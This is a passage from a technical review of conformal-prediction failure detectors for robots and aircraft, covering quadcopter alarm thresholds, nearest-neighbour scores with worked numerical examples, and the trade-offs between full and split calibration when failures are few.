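To keep this probability below a goal η, we choose ε no larger than η/β. In one experiment, an author watched 100 simulated quadcopter flights and flagged 52 as unsafe, so the estimate of β is 0.52. For a goal of 5%, ε is 0.05/0.52, or about 0.096. With 52 error states, the threshold is the 48th smallest score (k = 48).

The number of runs a person has watched limits how low the goal can be. With 52 failures in 100 runs, the lowest possible ε is 1/53, and multiplying by 0.52 gives an unwarned failure rate of about 1%. With nine failures in 100 runs, the lowest ε is 1/10, and multiplying by 0.09 gives 0.9%. Rarer failures raise the lowest possible miss rate but reduce the number of runs in which a miss can happen, and the two effects nearly cancel. Both figures treat the observed failure rate as exact, but Feldman and colleagues suggest a more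 cautious estimate of β if necessary.

They tested the bound in simulations of a quadcopter that had no information about where the obstacles were. They built the alarm 20 times, each time from 25 new failures, and checked it on 500 test runs. The share of runs that crashed without warning stayed at or below εβ for every ε from 1/26 to 25/26.

The bound does not directly limit crashes when an alert triggers a corrective action, because the correction may fail. Feldman and colleagues tried a backup controller that steered the quadcopter towards earlier safe flights after an alert. In one test of 50 runs with ε = 0.1, it reduced the crash rate from 52% to 14%, still above εβ, which was 5.2%. Over a larger set of simulations, the crash rate came close to εβ. They call εβ a heuristic guarantee here because it assumes that most crashes result from a missing alert. The value ε = 0.096 in the flight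 experiment was also chosen on this assumption.

### Detectors that calibrate on successful runs

Many recent failure detectors for robots are alarms of the second kind, which sound when a run looks unlike the successful ones. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, give two reasons for avoiding failure data. Causing failures can endanger the robot and its surroundings, and there are too many possible kinds of failure to record them all. An alarm built only from successful runs may also react to new kinds of failure.

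The same rank argument applies to these detectors. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) calibrates a detector on 19 successful runs for each task. The threshold is the largest of the 19 runs' highest scores. If the runs are exchangeable, the highest score in a new successful run exceeds this threshold with probability at most 1/20. This limits false alarms to 5% but does not limit misses. An alarm that never sounds would meet the same limit, and one whose scores were pure noise would miss about 95% of failures.

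Römer and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is about recognizing successes and that a similar result for failures would require failure data. Their detector raises an alarm only when the robot's observations look unfamiliar and its planned actions are also highly uncertain. They calibrated it on 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real-world task.

The experiments compared three types of threshold, and the theorem covers two of them. The better of those two missed 28% of failures and gave false alarms in 16% of successful runs. The third type, which has no guarantee, missed 9% of failures but gave false alarms in 35% of successful runs. It had the best overall score on a measure that rewards early detection. The experiments included unfamiliar objects and positions, to which the theorem does not apply.

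Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes Sentinel, a failure detector that checks whether the robot's successive plans are consistent and asks a vision-language model whether the robot is making progress. Sentinel detected over 97% of failures in the experiments. However, the theorem covers only the consistency check, and it limits false alarms rather than misses.

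Some detectors learn from failures but still use successes to set the threshold. *SAFE* (2025) introduced a detector that trains on both successful and failed runs. It reads the internal features of a vision-language-action model, which controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added runs with altered scenes or reworded instructions to SAFE's training and calibration data. Because both systems calibrate on scores from successful runs, the user's setting controls false alarms.

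*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) also trains on both kinds of run. Its monitor has one branch that assesses the current camera image and another that predicts the consequences of the next action. Either branch can raise the alarm, so even if each had a false alarm rate of at most α, the combined rate could be as high as 2α. In one test with α = 15%, the monitor missed 13 of 75 failures (17%) and gave false alarms in 21 of 75 successful runs (28%).

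Liu and colleagues do not claim an exact guarantee, because they take the threshold directly from the observed scores without the N + 1 correction. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) describes another detector calibrated on normal runs and treats its error level as approximate for the same reason.

| Detector | Examples that set the threshold | Rate it limits | Status of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Unsafe situations | Misses | Proved |
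| Feldman and colleagues | Error states from failed runs | Misses | Proved for whole runs |
| Römer and colleagues | Successful runs | False alarms | Proved for two of three threshold types |
| Agia | Successful runs | False alarms | Proved for the consistency check |
| *SAFE* | Successful runs | False alarms | Holds if runs are exchangeable |
| Rajaprakash and colleagues | Successful runs, some with altered conditions | False alarms | Approximate, since altered runs need not be exchangeable with the others |
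| *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* | 19 successful runs per task | False alarms | Holds if runs are exchangeable |
| Liu and colleagues | Successful runs | False alarms | Approximate |
| *Robot-WATCHDOG* | Normal runs | False alarms | Approximate |

A scarcity of failures does not fully explain the choice to calibrate on successful runs. The robot policy that Liu and colleagues tested failed in almost half its runs, and the surgical study used 320 failed runs for evaluation. Setting aside 19 failed runs for calibration would have been enough to limit the average miss rate to 5% for failures of the same kinds in the same proportions. The false alarm rate would then have depended on how well the score separated failures from successes.

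## A nearest-neighbour detector with a threshold computed in advance

The driver and grasping alarms could use every recorded failure for calibration because their scores came from predictors trained on other data. Without such a predictor, a developer must use the same few failures both to construct the score and to calibrate the alarm. Feldman and colleagues use a nearest-neighbour score that allows each failure to be used for both. Their method is a form of full conformal prediction, but the developer computes the threshold once, before the robot runs, instead of recomputing it for every new state.

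### The method

The score of a state is its distance to the nearest recorded error state. Given N error states and a target miss rate ε, the developer builds the alarm as follows:

1. Measure the distance from each error state to the nearest of the others. Call these distances α₁, …, α_N.
2. Sort them and take the k-th smallest as the radius r, where k is again (N + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up.
3. While the robot runs, give an alert whenever its current state lies within r of any error state.

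With straight-line distance, the suspected unsafe region C(ε) consists of balls of equal radius, one around each error state (Theorem V.2 in the paper). For 25 error states, the first step requires computing 300 distances, and each check during a run requires computing 25.

The method works with any measure of how different two states are. As with other conformal scores, the choice affects the number of false alarms but not the guarantee. In the quadcopter simulations, a state has nine numbers, three each for position, orientation and velocity. Recording position in centimetres instead of metres would give it far more weight than the other six numbers, and could change which error state is nearest.

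### A nine-point example

Suppose a single number describes the robot's state, and nine runs have failed at the values in the table.

| Error state | Nearest other error state | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 1.55 | 1.2 | 0.35 |
| 2.1 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 2.5 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| 3.1 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| 5.0 | 5.45 | 0.45 |
| 5.45 | 5.0 | 0.45 |
| 6.2 | 5.45 | 0.75 |

In increasing order, the distances are 0.2, 0.2, 0.35, 0.4, 0.4, 0.45, 0.45, 0.6 and 0.75. For a miss rate of 20%, k is 80% of 10, or 8, so r is the eighth distance, 0.6. Extending 0.6 to each side of every error state and merging the overlaps gives two intervals, from 0.4 to 3.7 and from 4.4 to 6.8, and the alarm sounds for any state in either one.

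For a miss rate of 10%, k is 9 and r is 0.75. The region grows to 0.25–3.85 and 4.25–6.95. The new radius comes from the most isolated failure, at 6.2, but it applies to all nine, including the closely spaced ones near 1.

### Why we can leave out the new state

Full conformal prediction normally adds the new state to the error states and scores all N + 1 points again. The steps above skip this, but the guarantee still holds by Theorem V.1. If the new error state and the N recorded ones are independent draws from the same distribution, and k is no larger than N, then the new one falls within r of a recorded one with probability at least 1 − ε.

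To prove it, let x be the new state and d(x, xᵢ) its distance from error state i. In the full method, x is one more possible neighbour for every error state, so the score of error state i is

sᵢ = min(αᵢ, d(x, xᵢ)) ≤ αᵢ.

Adding x can therefore shorten an old distance but never lengthen one. The k-th smallest distance cannot rise either, so the full method's threshold is at most r. Any state in the full method's region has a score at or below that threshold, and hence at or below r, so the region computed in advance contains the full method's region. Since the full method's region covers a new error state with probability at least 1 − ε, the region computed in advance does too.

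With a symmetric distance, meaning that d(x, xᵢ) = d(xᵢ, x), the two regions are identical. Take a new state at 3.3 in the example, with ε = 20%. It is 0.2 from the error state at 3.1, so its score is 0.2. Including it lowers the score of the state at 3.1 from 0.6 to 0.2, and the eighth smallest of the old scores from 0.6 to 0.45. The new state's score is below both thresholds, so the alarm sounds under either. The two thresholds always give the same result because a new state can only lower an old score to d(x, xᵢ), and the new state's own score is the smallest of all the d(x, xᵢ). No old score can therefore drop from above the new state's score to below it.

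In regression, leave-one-out scores computed without the new point have no such guarantee, because the new point's prediction uses one more observation, which can shift it in either direction. The nearest-neighbour alarm has the same mismatch, since a new state has N possible neighbours and each old state has only N − 1. But an extra neighbour can only lower the new state's score, which makes an alert more likely.

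Closely related scores need a correction. In *Efficient Nonparametric Conformal Prediction Regions*, Lei, Robins and Wasserman (2011) scored points by a kernel density estimate, which is a sum of small bumps, one on each data point. A new point adds its own bump, which raises the estimated density at its location. They found two regions that need no refitting, one inside the full conformal region and one outside it. Only the outer one keeps the guarantee in general, and they obtain that region by lowering the density threshold by roughly the height of one bump. If the bumps are narrow and an isolated failure sets the threshold, this correction lowers the threshold nearly to zero, and the region may cover almost everything. The nearest-neighbour score avoids the problem because no point counts as its own neighbour.

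### How far coverage can exceed the target

A larger region than necessary would catch more failures, but it would also produce more false alarms. Theorem V.3 limits the excess. If the distance is symmetric and no two pairs of points are equally far apart, the probability that the region contains a new error state is at most

1 − ε + 2/(N + 1).

Without ties between scores, the last term would be 1/(N + 1), which allows for rounding k up. The other 1/(N + 1) allows for ties, which occur between nearest-neighbour scores even when the data are continuous. For example, the error states at 1.0 and 1.2 are each other's nearest neighbours, so both have a score of 0.2. Only mutual nearest neighbours can tie here, because two scores can be equal only if both are the distance between the same two points. Each point has one nearest neighbour and so can belong to only one such pair, which means the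 new state's score can equal at most one old score.

Ties can only raise coverage. With at most one tie, coverage lies between k/(N + 1) and (k + 1)/(N + 1). For 25 error states and a target of 80%, k is 21, so coverage is between 80.8% and 84.6%.

Such pairs are common. *On the Number of Reflexive and Shared Nearest Neighbor Pairs* (Bahadır and Ceyhan, 2016) confirms that n points scattered uniformly over an interval form n/3 mutual pairs on average, so about two-thirds of the points share their score with another. The nine error states form three pairs, exactly the average. Shared scores mean that the region sometimes stays the same when the target coverage changes. The fourth and fifth smallest distances are both 0.4, so targets of 40% and 50% give the same radius.

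On average, though, ties raise coverage only slightly. Each mutual pair adds 1/(N + 1) to the coverage at just one value of k. Averaged over the N values of k, ties among uniformly scattered points add 1/(3N), or 1.3 percentage points for 25 error states. The effect is greatest when k = 1, because the smallest distance always belongs to a mutual pair. Coverage is then 2/(N + 1), twice what it would be without ties.

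### The p-value as a running safety score

The alarm can also show how close a state is to triggering it, using the conformal p-value. To compute the p-value, we count how many of the distances calculated in advance are at least as large as the state's score, add one, and divide by N + 1.

A new state at 3.75 is 0.65 from the nearest error state, at 3.1. Only one of the nine distances, 0.75, is at least that large, so the p-value is 2/10, or 0.2. This agrees with the two regions found earlier, since 3.75 is inside the region for ε = 10% but outside the one for ε = 20%.

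If the robot's state drifts from 4.0 towards 3.1, its p-value rises in steps:

| State | Distance to 3.1 | Old distances at least as large | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 3.75 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 3.6 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 3.3 | 0.2 | 9 | 1.0 |

The alarm should sound when the p-value exceeds ε. Feldman and colleagues print the rule as "at least ε", which is wrong when the two are equal. For example, the state at 3.75 would set off the alarm at ε = 20%, although it lies outside that region.

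A high p-value, rather than a low one, is the warning here, because the alarm tests whether the state resembles past failures. A p-value of 0.2 means that, on average, at most 20% of new error states would look at least this unlike the recorded ones. It is not a 20% chance of failure. The p-value cannot fall below 1/(N + 1), so with nine recorded failures, even a state far from all of them has a p-value of 0.1.

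Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, propose showing this number to test pilots, who fly aircraft whose exact behaviour is still unknown. They simulated a manoeuvre in which the pilot pushes the rudder one way and then the other, for a second each. The simulator varied the aircraft's characteristics from run to run, and a run became unsafe if the sideways acceleration reached half the acceleration of gravity. They collected 50 unsafe runs and recorded the state of each a quarter of a second before it reached that limit, so that an alert would give the pilot time to react.

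The monitor uses the last three readings to predict the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead, then computes the p-value of the predicted state. The pilot aborts the manoeuvre if the p-value rises above the chosen miss rate. In one simulated run that became unsafe, the p-value peaked about a quarter of a second before the aircraft reached the limit, while in a safe run it stayed at its lowest value throughout.

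### Adding the safe states

So far the alarm has ignored the runs that went well. A state may be fairly close to an old failure and closer still to many places where the robot has flown safely, and sounding the alarm there is probably a mistake. Feldman and colleagues therefore subtract the distance to the nearest safe state:

score of x = (distance to nearest error state) − (distance to nearest safe state).

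The score is low when x is near a failure and far from any safe example. In the paper's simulations, the score gave fewer false alarms than either distance alone.

This no longer looks like a nearest-neighbour score, but a small rearrangement shows that it is one. Let b(x) be the distance from x to the nearest safe state. It does not depend on which error state we compare x with, so we can subtract it before looking for the nearest error state instead of afterwards:

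score of x = min over i of [d(xᵢ, x) − b(x)].

The expression in brackets is a new measure of how unlike xᵢ and x are. It can be negative, and it is asymmetric, because swapping xᵢ and x changes which of them we compare with the safe states. The proof of Theorem V.1 still holds, because it uses only the fact that adding a candidate cannot raise a minimum. The developer therefore finds each αᵢ by applying the new score to error state i, leaving that state out of the first distance, and takes the k-th smallest as before. Dividing by b(x), as in the ratio Shafer and Vovk used for the irises, would also fit this form.

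Suppose the robot in the example has also been seen in safe states at 0, 4 and 8, and we use squared distances. Squaring made no difference to the original score, because applying the same increasing function to every score leaves a conformal region unchanged, but it does matter when the score is a difference of two distances. The error state at 3.1 now has a score of 0.6² − 0.9², or −0.45, which is the highest of the nine. At ε = 10%, r is therefore −0.45, and the region runs from 0.725 to 3.3 and from 4.725 to 6.975. The gap around the safe state at 4, where the detector gives no warning, has grown from 0.4 to about 1.4. The state at 3.75 now scores 0.65² − 0.25², or 0.36. All nine error states score lower, so its p-value falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

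With an asymmetric measure, the region computed in advance can be strictly larger than the full method's. For example, a state at 3.25 has a score of −0.54, which is below the precomputed threshold of −0.45, so the alarm sounds. The full method first includes 3.25 among the error states, which makes it the nearest neighbour of 3.1 and lowers that state's score from −0.45 to −0.79. The highest score among the original error states is then −0.79, which is below −0.54, so the full method does not sound the alarm at 3.25.

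For asymmetric measures, Feldman and colleagues give the upper limit on coverage as

1 − ε + 1/(N + 1) + 1/N.

This is Theorem V.4. The term 1/(N + 1) again comes from rounding, since mutual nearest neighbours no longer have to tie. The 1/N is meant to be the probability that including the new state would lower the threshold, but the argument for it is doubtful. The proof sorts the error states by how isolated they are, then assumes that the new state is no more likely than any recorded one to be the nearest neighbour of a state high in that order. But such a state ranks high because its recorded neighbours are far away, and the ranking does not take the new state into account. In a simulation with 30 error states, average coverage did stay within the limit. The lower limit, on which the miss rate depends, does not use this argument.

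### Why the region has flat sides

With squared straight-line distance, a state x belongs to the region if, for some error state xᵢ, the following holds for every safe state yⱼ:

‖xᵢ − x‖² − ‖yⱼ − x‖² ≤ r.

Both squares contain the term ‖x‖², which cancels. What remains is linear in x:

2(yⱼ − xᵢ) · x ≤ r + ‖yⱼ‖² − ‖xᵢ‖².

Each such inequality describes a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the line from the error state to the safe state. When r is zero, the boundary passes through the midpoint between the two states, and a negative r moves it towards the error state. For one error state, the half-spaces for all M safe states intersect in a polyhedron, a shape with flat faces. The whole region is the union of N such polyhedra, each with at most M faces. In the one-dimensional example, the polyhedra are intervals.

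Feldman and colleagues' backup controller treats the polyhedra as obstacles. Their flat faces make planning easier because avoiding each polyhedron becomes a linear constraint on the planned path.

Unlike a ball, a polyhedron can be unbounded. If we remove the safe state at 8 from the example, the alarm sounds at every value above 4.725, because the nearest example is then the unsafe one at 6.2. It never sounds below 0.725, because the nearest example there is the safe state at 0. Far from all the data, whether the alarm sounds therefore depends on whether the outermost example on that side is safe or unsafe.

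### The link with likelihood ratios

Classical statistics also justifies the subtraction. If we knew how probable each state was among failures and among safe states, we could base the alarm on the ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio. For any given miss rate, this alarm would have the lowest possible false alarm rate.

Neither distribution is known, but we can estimate both by placing a narrow bell curve on every recorded example. The nearest example then dominates the estimate, and the logarithm of the density is approximately a constant minus a multiple of the squared distance to that example. Subtracting one logarithm from the other leaves the difference of squared distances. The approximation improves as the bell curves narrow, but very narrow curves on a few dozen failures give a poor estimate of the true density. The argument therefore gives a reason to try this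 score but does not prove that it will separate safe from unsafe states well.

### The distance must not learn from the error states

Distances between raw inputs are often uninformative. Two camera images can differ in almost every pixel even when they show nearly the same scene, so it helps to convert each image to a shorter list of numbers, called a representation, and measure the distance between representations. Feldman and colleagues allow any representation whose training does not use the error states that set the threshold.

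An extreme case shows why. A representation could move all nine error states in the example to a single location and leave every other state where it was. The distances between error states would then all be zero, so r would be zero too, and the alarm would again sound only at exact repeats. Theorem V.1 does not apply, because the representation treats the recorded failures differently from the next failure.

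Any score fitted to its own calibration data risks losing coverage, as *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) notes, and the loss can be large when data are scarce. *Calibration Count Reuse* (2026) tested classifiers that reused their calibration data. With two calibration observations per class, coverage was between 64% and 85% in nine tests, against a target of 90%. None of the nine showed a clear shortfall with 20 per class.

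In practice, a developer can break the condition without training anything. Some ordinary steps that do so are:

- trying several distance measures and keeping the one that gives the smallest radius or the fewest false alarms with the recorded failures
- scaling each measurement by how much it varies among the error states
- deleting safe states that lie suspiciously close to a recorded failure.

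The last of these makes the recorded failures look more clearly unsafe than new ones will, because no one has removed the safe states around a new failure.

The developer can still fix the distance measure in advance, use a model trained on unrelated data, or fit the representation to safe runs. For a quadcopter that steers by camera, Feldman and colleagues compared a pretrained image model with representations fitted only to safe flights, each of which reduced an image of 7,500 numbers to 400. In the flight-testing study, they also used only safe runs to fit the model that predicts the aircraft's next state. The safe runs can be reused as the safe examples in the score because the threshold comes only from the error states.

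The guarantee can also hold when the distance is tuned on the error states, as long as the tuning includes the new state and treats it the same as the others. *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* (2024) takes this approach to choosing among several models. It treats the choice as part of the fit and repeats it with the new point included. The alarm would have to retune its distance for every state the robot reaches, so the threshold could no longer be computed in advance.

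A method that learns from labelled safe and unsafe examples is harder to use here. Large margin nearest neighbour, which Feldman and colleagues list among the useful techniques, adjusts the distance so that examples with the same label move closer together. To train it without using the calibration data, a developer would have to set aside some of the 25 failures, leaving fewer for calibration.

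## What a hold-out set costs when failures are few

A developer with 25 recorded failures can use some of them to fit the score and the rest to set the threshold, or use all 25 for both. The argument for using all 25 twice, as full conformal prediction does, rests on four premises:

1. The developer needs the failures to shape the score.
2. Holding some of them out restricts the miss rates that the alarm can guarantee.
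3. Holding some out also leaves too few to fit the score well.
4. The full version of a model separates safe from unsafe states at least as well as the split version of the same model.

The restriction on miss rates follows from arithmetic. The other three premises depend on the model and the data, and each has exceptions.

### When the failures need not shape the score

If the developer fixes the score without using any failures, all 25 failures can go into calibration and no hold-out set is needed. Ordinary split conformal prediction then applies, and the lowest miss rate it can guarantee is 1/26, the same as for the full method. The fixed score could be the distance to an obstacle in a simulator's forecast, a pretrained model's estimate of the chance of success, or a state's distance from the recorded safe runs. Luo and colleagues had such scores for their driver alerts and robot grasps,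 so the split form could guarantee them as low a miss rate as the full method.

Feldman and colleagues tested an alarm with a fixed score in simulated quadcopter flights. It ignored the positions of past failures and sounded when the quadcopter was too far from every recorded safe state. They point out that their method then reduces to split conformal prediction, with every failure used for calibration. The limit on unwarned crashes held, but the alarm performed poorly because a new flight could start far from all the recorded safe ones. A score that also used the distance to past failures did better, so the failures must have contained useful information that was missing from the safe runs.

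A good fixed score can still be the better choice. The grasping alarm already gave few false alarms, so using the failures to construct its score could not have improved the alarm much.

A middle course is to take the representation from a pretrained image model and use the recorded failures as reference points for a nearest-neighbour score. Because this score still depends on the failures, the developer needs either a hold-out set or full conformal prediction.

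### Which miss rates remain within reach

For scores without ties, the formula for k gives an average miss rate of

⌊(N + 1)ε⌋ / (N + 1),

where the brackets mean rounding down and N is the number of failures used for calibration. The miss rate is therefore the largest multiple of 1/(N + 1) that does not exceed ε. With all 25 failures, the possible rates are multiples of 1/26, or 3.8%. If the developer fits the score on 15 failures and calibrates on the other 10, they are multiples of 1/11, or 9.1%.

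| Target miss rate (ε) | Average miss rate with 25 failures used twice | Average miss rate with 15 for fitting and 10 for calibration | Which is nearer the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.8% | 0%, with constant alerts | 25 used twice |
| 10% | 7.7% | 9.1% | 15 and 10 |
| 15% | 11.5% | 9.1% | 25 used twice |
| 20% | 19.2% | 18.2% | 25 used twice |
| 30% | 26.9% | 27.3% | 15 and 10 |

At ε = 10%, the smaller calibration set comes nearer the target because 1/11 is only just below 10%, while the largest multiple of 1/26 below 10% is 2/26, or 7.7%. The smaller set also comes nearer for any other ε from 1/11 up to 3/26 (about 9.1% to 11.5%) and in nine other narrow bands. Together, the ten bands cover 5/26, or 19%, of the range from 0 to 1. Ties between nearest-neighbour distances can widen the gap. With 25 failures and ε = 10%, they can lower the miss rate from 7.7% to as little as 3.8%.

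We can remove the effect of rounding by choosing at random between two neighbouring thresholds when we build the alarm. With 25 failures and a 10% target, we use the 23rd smallest score with probability 60% and the 24th smallest with probability 40%. The miss rate is then 0.6 × 3/26 + 0.4 × 2/26, which is exactly 10%.

With 10 calibration failures, no threshold is useful at ε = 5%, so the developer can reach that level only by also sounding some alarms at random. A bound proved by Luo and colleagues implies a false alarm rate of at least 45% for any rule that uses only the order of the scores. This is a serious limitation, unlike the minor inconvenience of rounding at ε = 10% with 25 failures.

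The effect of rounding also appears in regression simulations. *Conformalized Regression for Continuous Bounded Outcomes* (2025) compares the two methods on quantities confined to a fixed range, with a coverage target of 90%. In one case with 50 data points, the full method covered 90.4% of new values and the split method covered 92.4%. The difference shrank with more data. If the split method used half the data for calibration, rounding alone would produce nearly the same figures, since coverage is 46/51 (90.2%) with 50 scores and 24/26 (92.3%) with 25.

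The developer could hold out more than 10 of the 25 failures. A guaranteed miss rate of 5% requires at least 19 for calibration, which leaves six for fitting the score. A rate of 4% requires 24, which leaves one.

### How much the fit suffers

In *Cross-conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) observes that the split method leaves a different part of the data unused at each stage, and proposes a form of cross-validation to use more of the data.

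The loss matters most when each observation is hard to obtain. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) deals with surrogate models, which are fast approximations to slow computer simulations. Engineers often have only a few simulation runs to build one from. The paper warns that splitting the data can make the model worse, and it uses the split method only for comparison, on test functions that can supply plenty of data. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) likewise recommends full conformal prediction when making the most of the data is the main concern.

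There is no simple rule for dividing the data. According to *Design-based conformal prediction*, using more of the data to fit the model tends to improve it and shorten its prediction intervals, but the smaller calibration set makes their length more variable. In *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction*, Das, Yaghooti and colleagues (2026) derive the proportion that gives the shortest intervals and describe a way to estimate it from data. Their optimality theory describes what happens as samples grow large, so it may be a poor guide to dividing 25 failures.

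With so few failures, the result of a split depends heavily on which ones go into each part. The nine failures in the earlier example are at 1.0, 1.2, 1.55, 2.1, 2.5, 3.1, 5.0, 5.45 and 6.2. At ε = 20%, the nearest-neighbour alarm that uses all nine both as reference points and for calibration has a radius of 0.6 and sounds over a total length of 5.7. A split version can use five failures as reference points and the other four for calibration. Its radius is then the largest distance from a calibration failure to its nearest reference point.

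| Reference points | Calibration failures | Radius | Where the alarm sounds | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 1.55, 2.5, 5.0, 6.2 | 1.2, 2.1, 3.1, 5.45 | 0.6 | 0.4 to 3.1 and 4.4 to 6.8 | 5.1 |
| 1.0, 1.2, 1.55, 2.1, 3.1 | 2.5, 5.0, 5.45, 6.2 | 3.1 | −2.1 to 6.2 | 8.3 |

When the reference points are spread over both groups of failures, the alarm region is smaller than the full method's. But when the three highest failures all go into calibration, no reference point lies near them, so the radius must grow from 3.1 to 6.2 and the alarm sounds throughout the gap between the groups. This happens in six of the 126 possible divisions, or about 5%. The developer cannot keep redividing the failures until the region is small, because that would also tune the alarm to its calibration data.

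#### The obstacle task

Feldman and colleagues also compared the detector with standard classifiers on their simulated flights among unknown obstacles. They used random forests (which average the predictions of many decision trees), support vector machines and neural networks. They tested each with and without class balancing, which gives the few unsafe examples the same total weight as the many safe ones.

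When the researchers fitted a classifier to all the data, it had a single miss rate that the user could not choose. To control the miss rate, they also fitted each classifier to 15 of the 25 failures and calibrated it on the other 10. They chose 10 so that the possible miss rates would be close enough together. The nearest-neighbour detector, which combined the distances to unsafe and safe states, used all 25 failures for both fitting and calibration. Every method received the same data in each of the 20 repetitions.

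Across the range of ε, the nearest-neighbour detector separated safe from unsafe runs better than the neural networks, the support vector machines and the random forest without class balancing. The class-balanced random forest did about as well as the nearest-neighbour detector.

This comparison changes both the type of model and the number of failures available to it. A neural network trained on 15 failures may do badly because it needs far more than all 25. A nearest-neighbour detector trained on 15 failures, with 10 held out, would have shown the effect of the hold-out set more directly, but the comparison did not include one. It also left out full conformal versions of the classifiers, which would have required 26 fits for every new state.

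The random forest's performance suggests a well-chosen classifier can make up for having 10 fewer failures to fit on. The classifier still cannot guarantee a miss rate below 1/11 without alerting constantly or at random. Feldman and colleagues say their detector will not always beat standard classifiers. They recommend it because it needs no separate calibration data or parameter tuning, and because its alarm region has an explicit shape that a controller can steer around.

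#### The camera task

In the second task, a neural network flew a quadcopter through a gate using camera images and a short record of the flight. The images came from a realistic simulator built from photographs of a real room. The researchers varied the quadcopter's starting state, mass and thrust between runs. One of them watched 200 runs and stopped those in which the quadcopter veered so far that it seemed unlikely to pass through the gate. This produced 45 unsafe runs and 155 safe ones.

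They built the alarm 20 times, each time from 30 randomly chosen unsafe runs and 100 safe ones, and tested it on the remaining 15 unsafe and 55 safe runs. They tried four representations of the images:

- **Principal component analysis (PCA)** describes each image as a mixture of the patterns that account for most of the variation among images.
- **Kernel PCA** extends this to curved relationships that ordinary PCA cannot represent.
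- **An autoencoder** is a neural network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them.
- **CLIP** is a large model that other researchers had already trained on images and captions.

The average miss rate stayed below ε with all four image representations. PCA and kernel PCA gave the fewest false alarms. The autoencoder had only 100 safe flights to learn from, and CLIP's features were not specific to this task. Feldman and colleagues suggest that more flexible representations could do better with more data. Converting and checking an image took 0.4 to 23.8 milliseconds on average, depending on the representation.

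With 30 failures used for both fitting and calibration, the lowest miss rate the alarm can guarantee is 1/31, or 3.2%. Holding out 12 of them for calibration, the same share as in the obstacle task, would raise this to 1/13, or 7.7%. The experiment shows that the method can work with images and a few dozen failures. It included no split-calibrated detector, so it does not measure how much a hold-out set would have weakened the fit. The evidence also comes from one room and one person's labels, and all 20 repetitions drew on the same 45 failures.

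### Whether the full version of a model discriminates as well

The full method gives the model more data, but it also refits the model with each new state labelled "unsafe", which is wrong when the state is safe. A flexible model may fit the false label so closely that the safe state no longer stands out from the unsafe examples. The limit on the miss rate still holds, but the alarm raises more false alerts.

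A decision tree can be the most extreme example of this. The tree splits the data with yes-or-no questions, and if it keeps splitting until every group contains only one label, it fits all its data perfectly. Suppose the score is low when the tree gives the "unsafe" label a high probability. When we add a safe state as "unsafe", the tree puts it in its own group and gives it a 100% probability of being unsafe. Every recorded failure also gets 100%, so all the scores tie and the alarm sounds. The same happens for every new state unless it exactly matches a recorded safe one. A tree fitted without the new state, to only 15 failures, can at least tell some states apart.

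Linusson, Johansson and colleagues (2014), in *Efficiency Comparison of Unstable Transductive and Inductive Conformal Classifiers*, compared the full and split forms of three types of classifier by how informative their prediction sets were. Decision trees and random forests did substantially better in the split form, while support vector machines did better in the full form. In their account, the full form's advantage depends on whether the score overfits test examples that the procedure has given the wrong label. They observe that researchers had treated this advantage as almost self-evident.

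#### How strongly a candidate label pulls the model

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?*, explain when a false label's influence on the model outweighs the benefit of more data. They use "formability" to mean a model's tendency to move towards whatever label we give a new point. Their theory treats the model as a collection of plausible fits, each weighted by how well it agrees with the data so far.

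Suppose two fits have equal weight, and they give a new state probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5 of being unsafe. The average is 0.3. If we now add the state to the data as "unsafe", the rules of probability multiply each fit's weight by the probability it gave to that label. The weights become 1/6 and 5/6, and the average rises to 0.43. In general,

increase in probability = variance between the fits / average probability before the label was added.

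Here the variance is 0.04, so the increase is 0.04/0.3, or about 0.13. If the two fits had given 0.28 and 0.32, the average would still have been 0.3, but the increase would have been only about 0.001. A false label therefore has the most influence where fits to the data can differ widely, such as in a region with few recorded examples.

To see the effect on the prediction set, we can look at a label's margin, which is its probability minus the threshold. The set contains the label if the margin is zero or more. Zargarbashi and colleagues divide the margin in the full method into four parts:

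full margin = split margin + effect of fitting to the calibration data + pull on the new point − change in the threshold.

Fitting to the calibration data should lower the margins of wrong labels, which is the benefit people expect from the full method. But the full method also fits the model to the candidate label at the test point, which raises that label's margin even when it is wrong. Adding the candidate also changes the fit at the calibration points, which moves the threshold.

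Researchers compared the full and split methods on small photographs in ten classes and on a network of linked research papers. With few calibration points, the full method's model partly fit the false labels it tried, which made its prediction sets larger than the split method's. The gap narrowed and then reversed as they added calibration data or reduced the number of features describing each example. A developer with a few dozen failures and many measurements of each is closer to the conditions in which the full method did badly.

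However, their split version used an existing model and calibrated it on all the points that the full version used for further fitting, so it lost no data to a hold-out set. The result is evidence against refitting a reasonable pretrained model on very few examples, but a developer without such a model would have to divide the examples between fitting and calibration to use the split version.

#### Comparisons that favour the full method

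Silva-Rodríguez, Fillioux and colleagues (2025), in *Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models*, also started from pretrained models, but found a clear advantage for the full method. Their models match medical images with written descriptions. The nine tasks covered tissue samples, photographs of the retina and chest X-rays, with between 4 and 19 possible categories. For the main results they had 16 labelled images per category, or 64 to 304 in total, and repeated each experiment 20 times. They compared three procedures:

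- The split version left the pretrained model unchanged and used all the labelled images for calibration.
- A naive version adapted the model to the labelled images and then calibrated on the same images.
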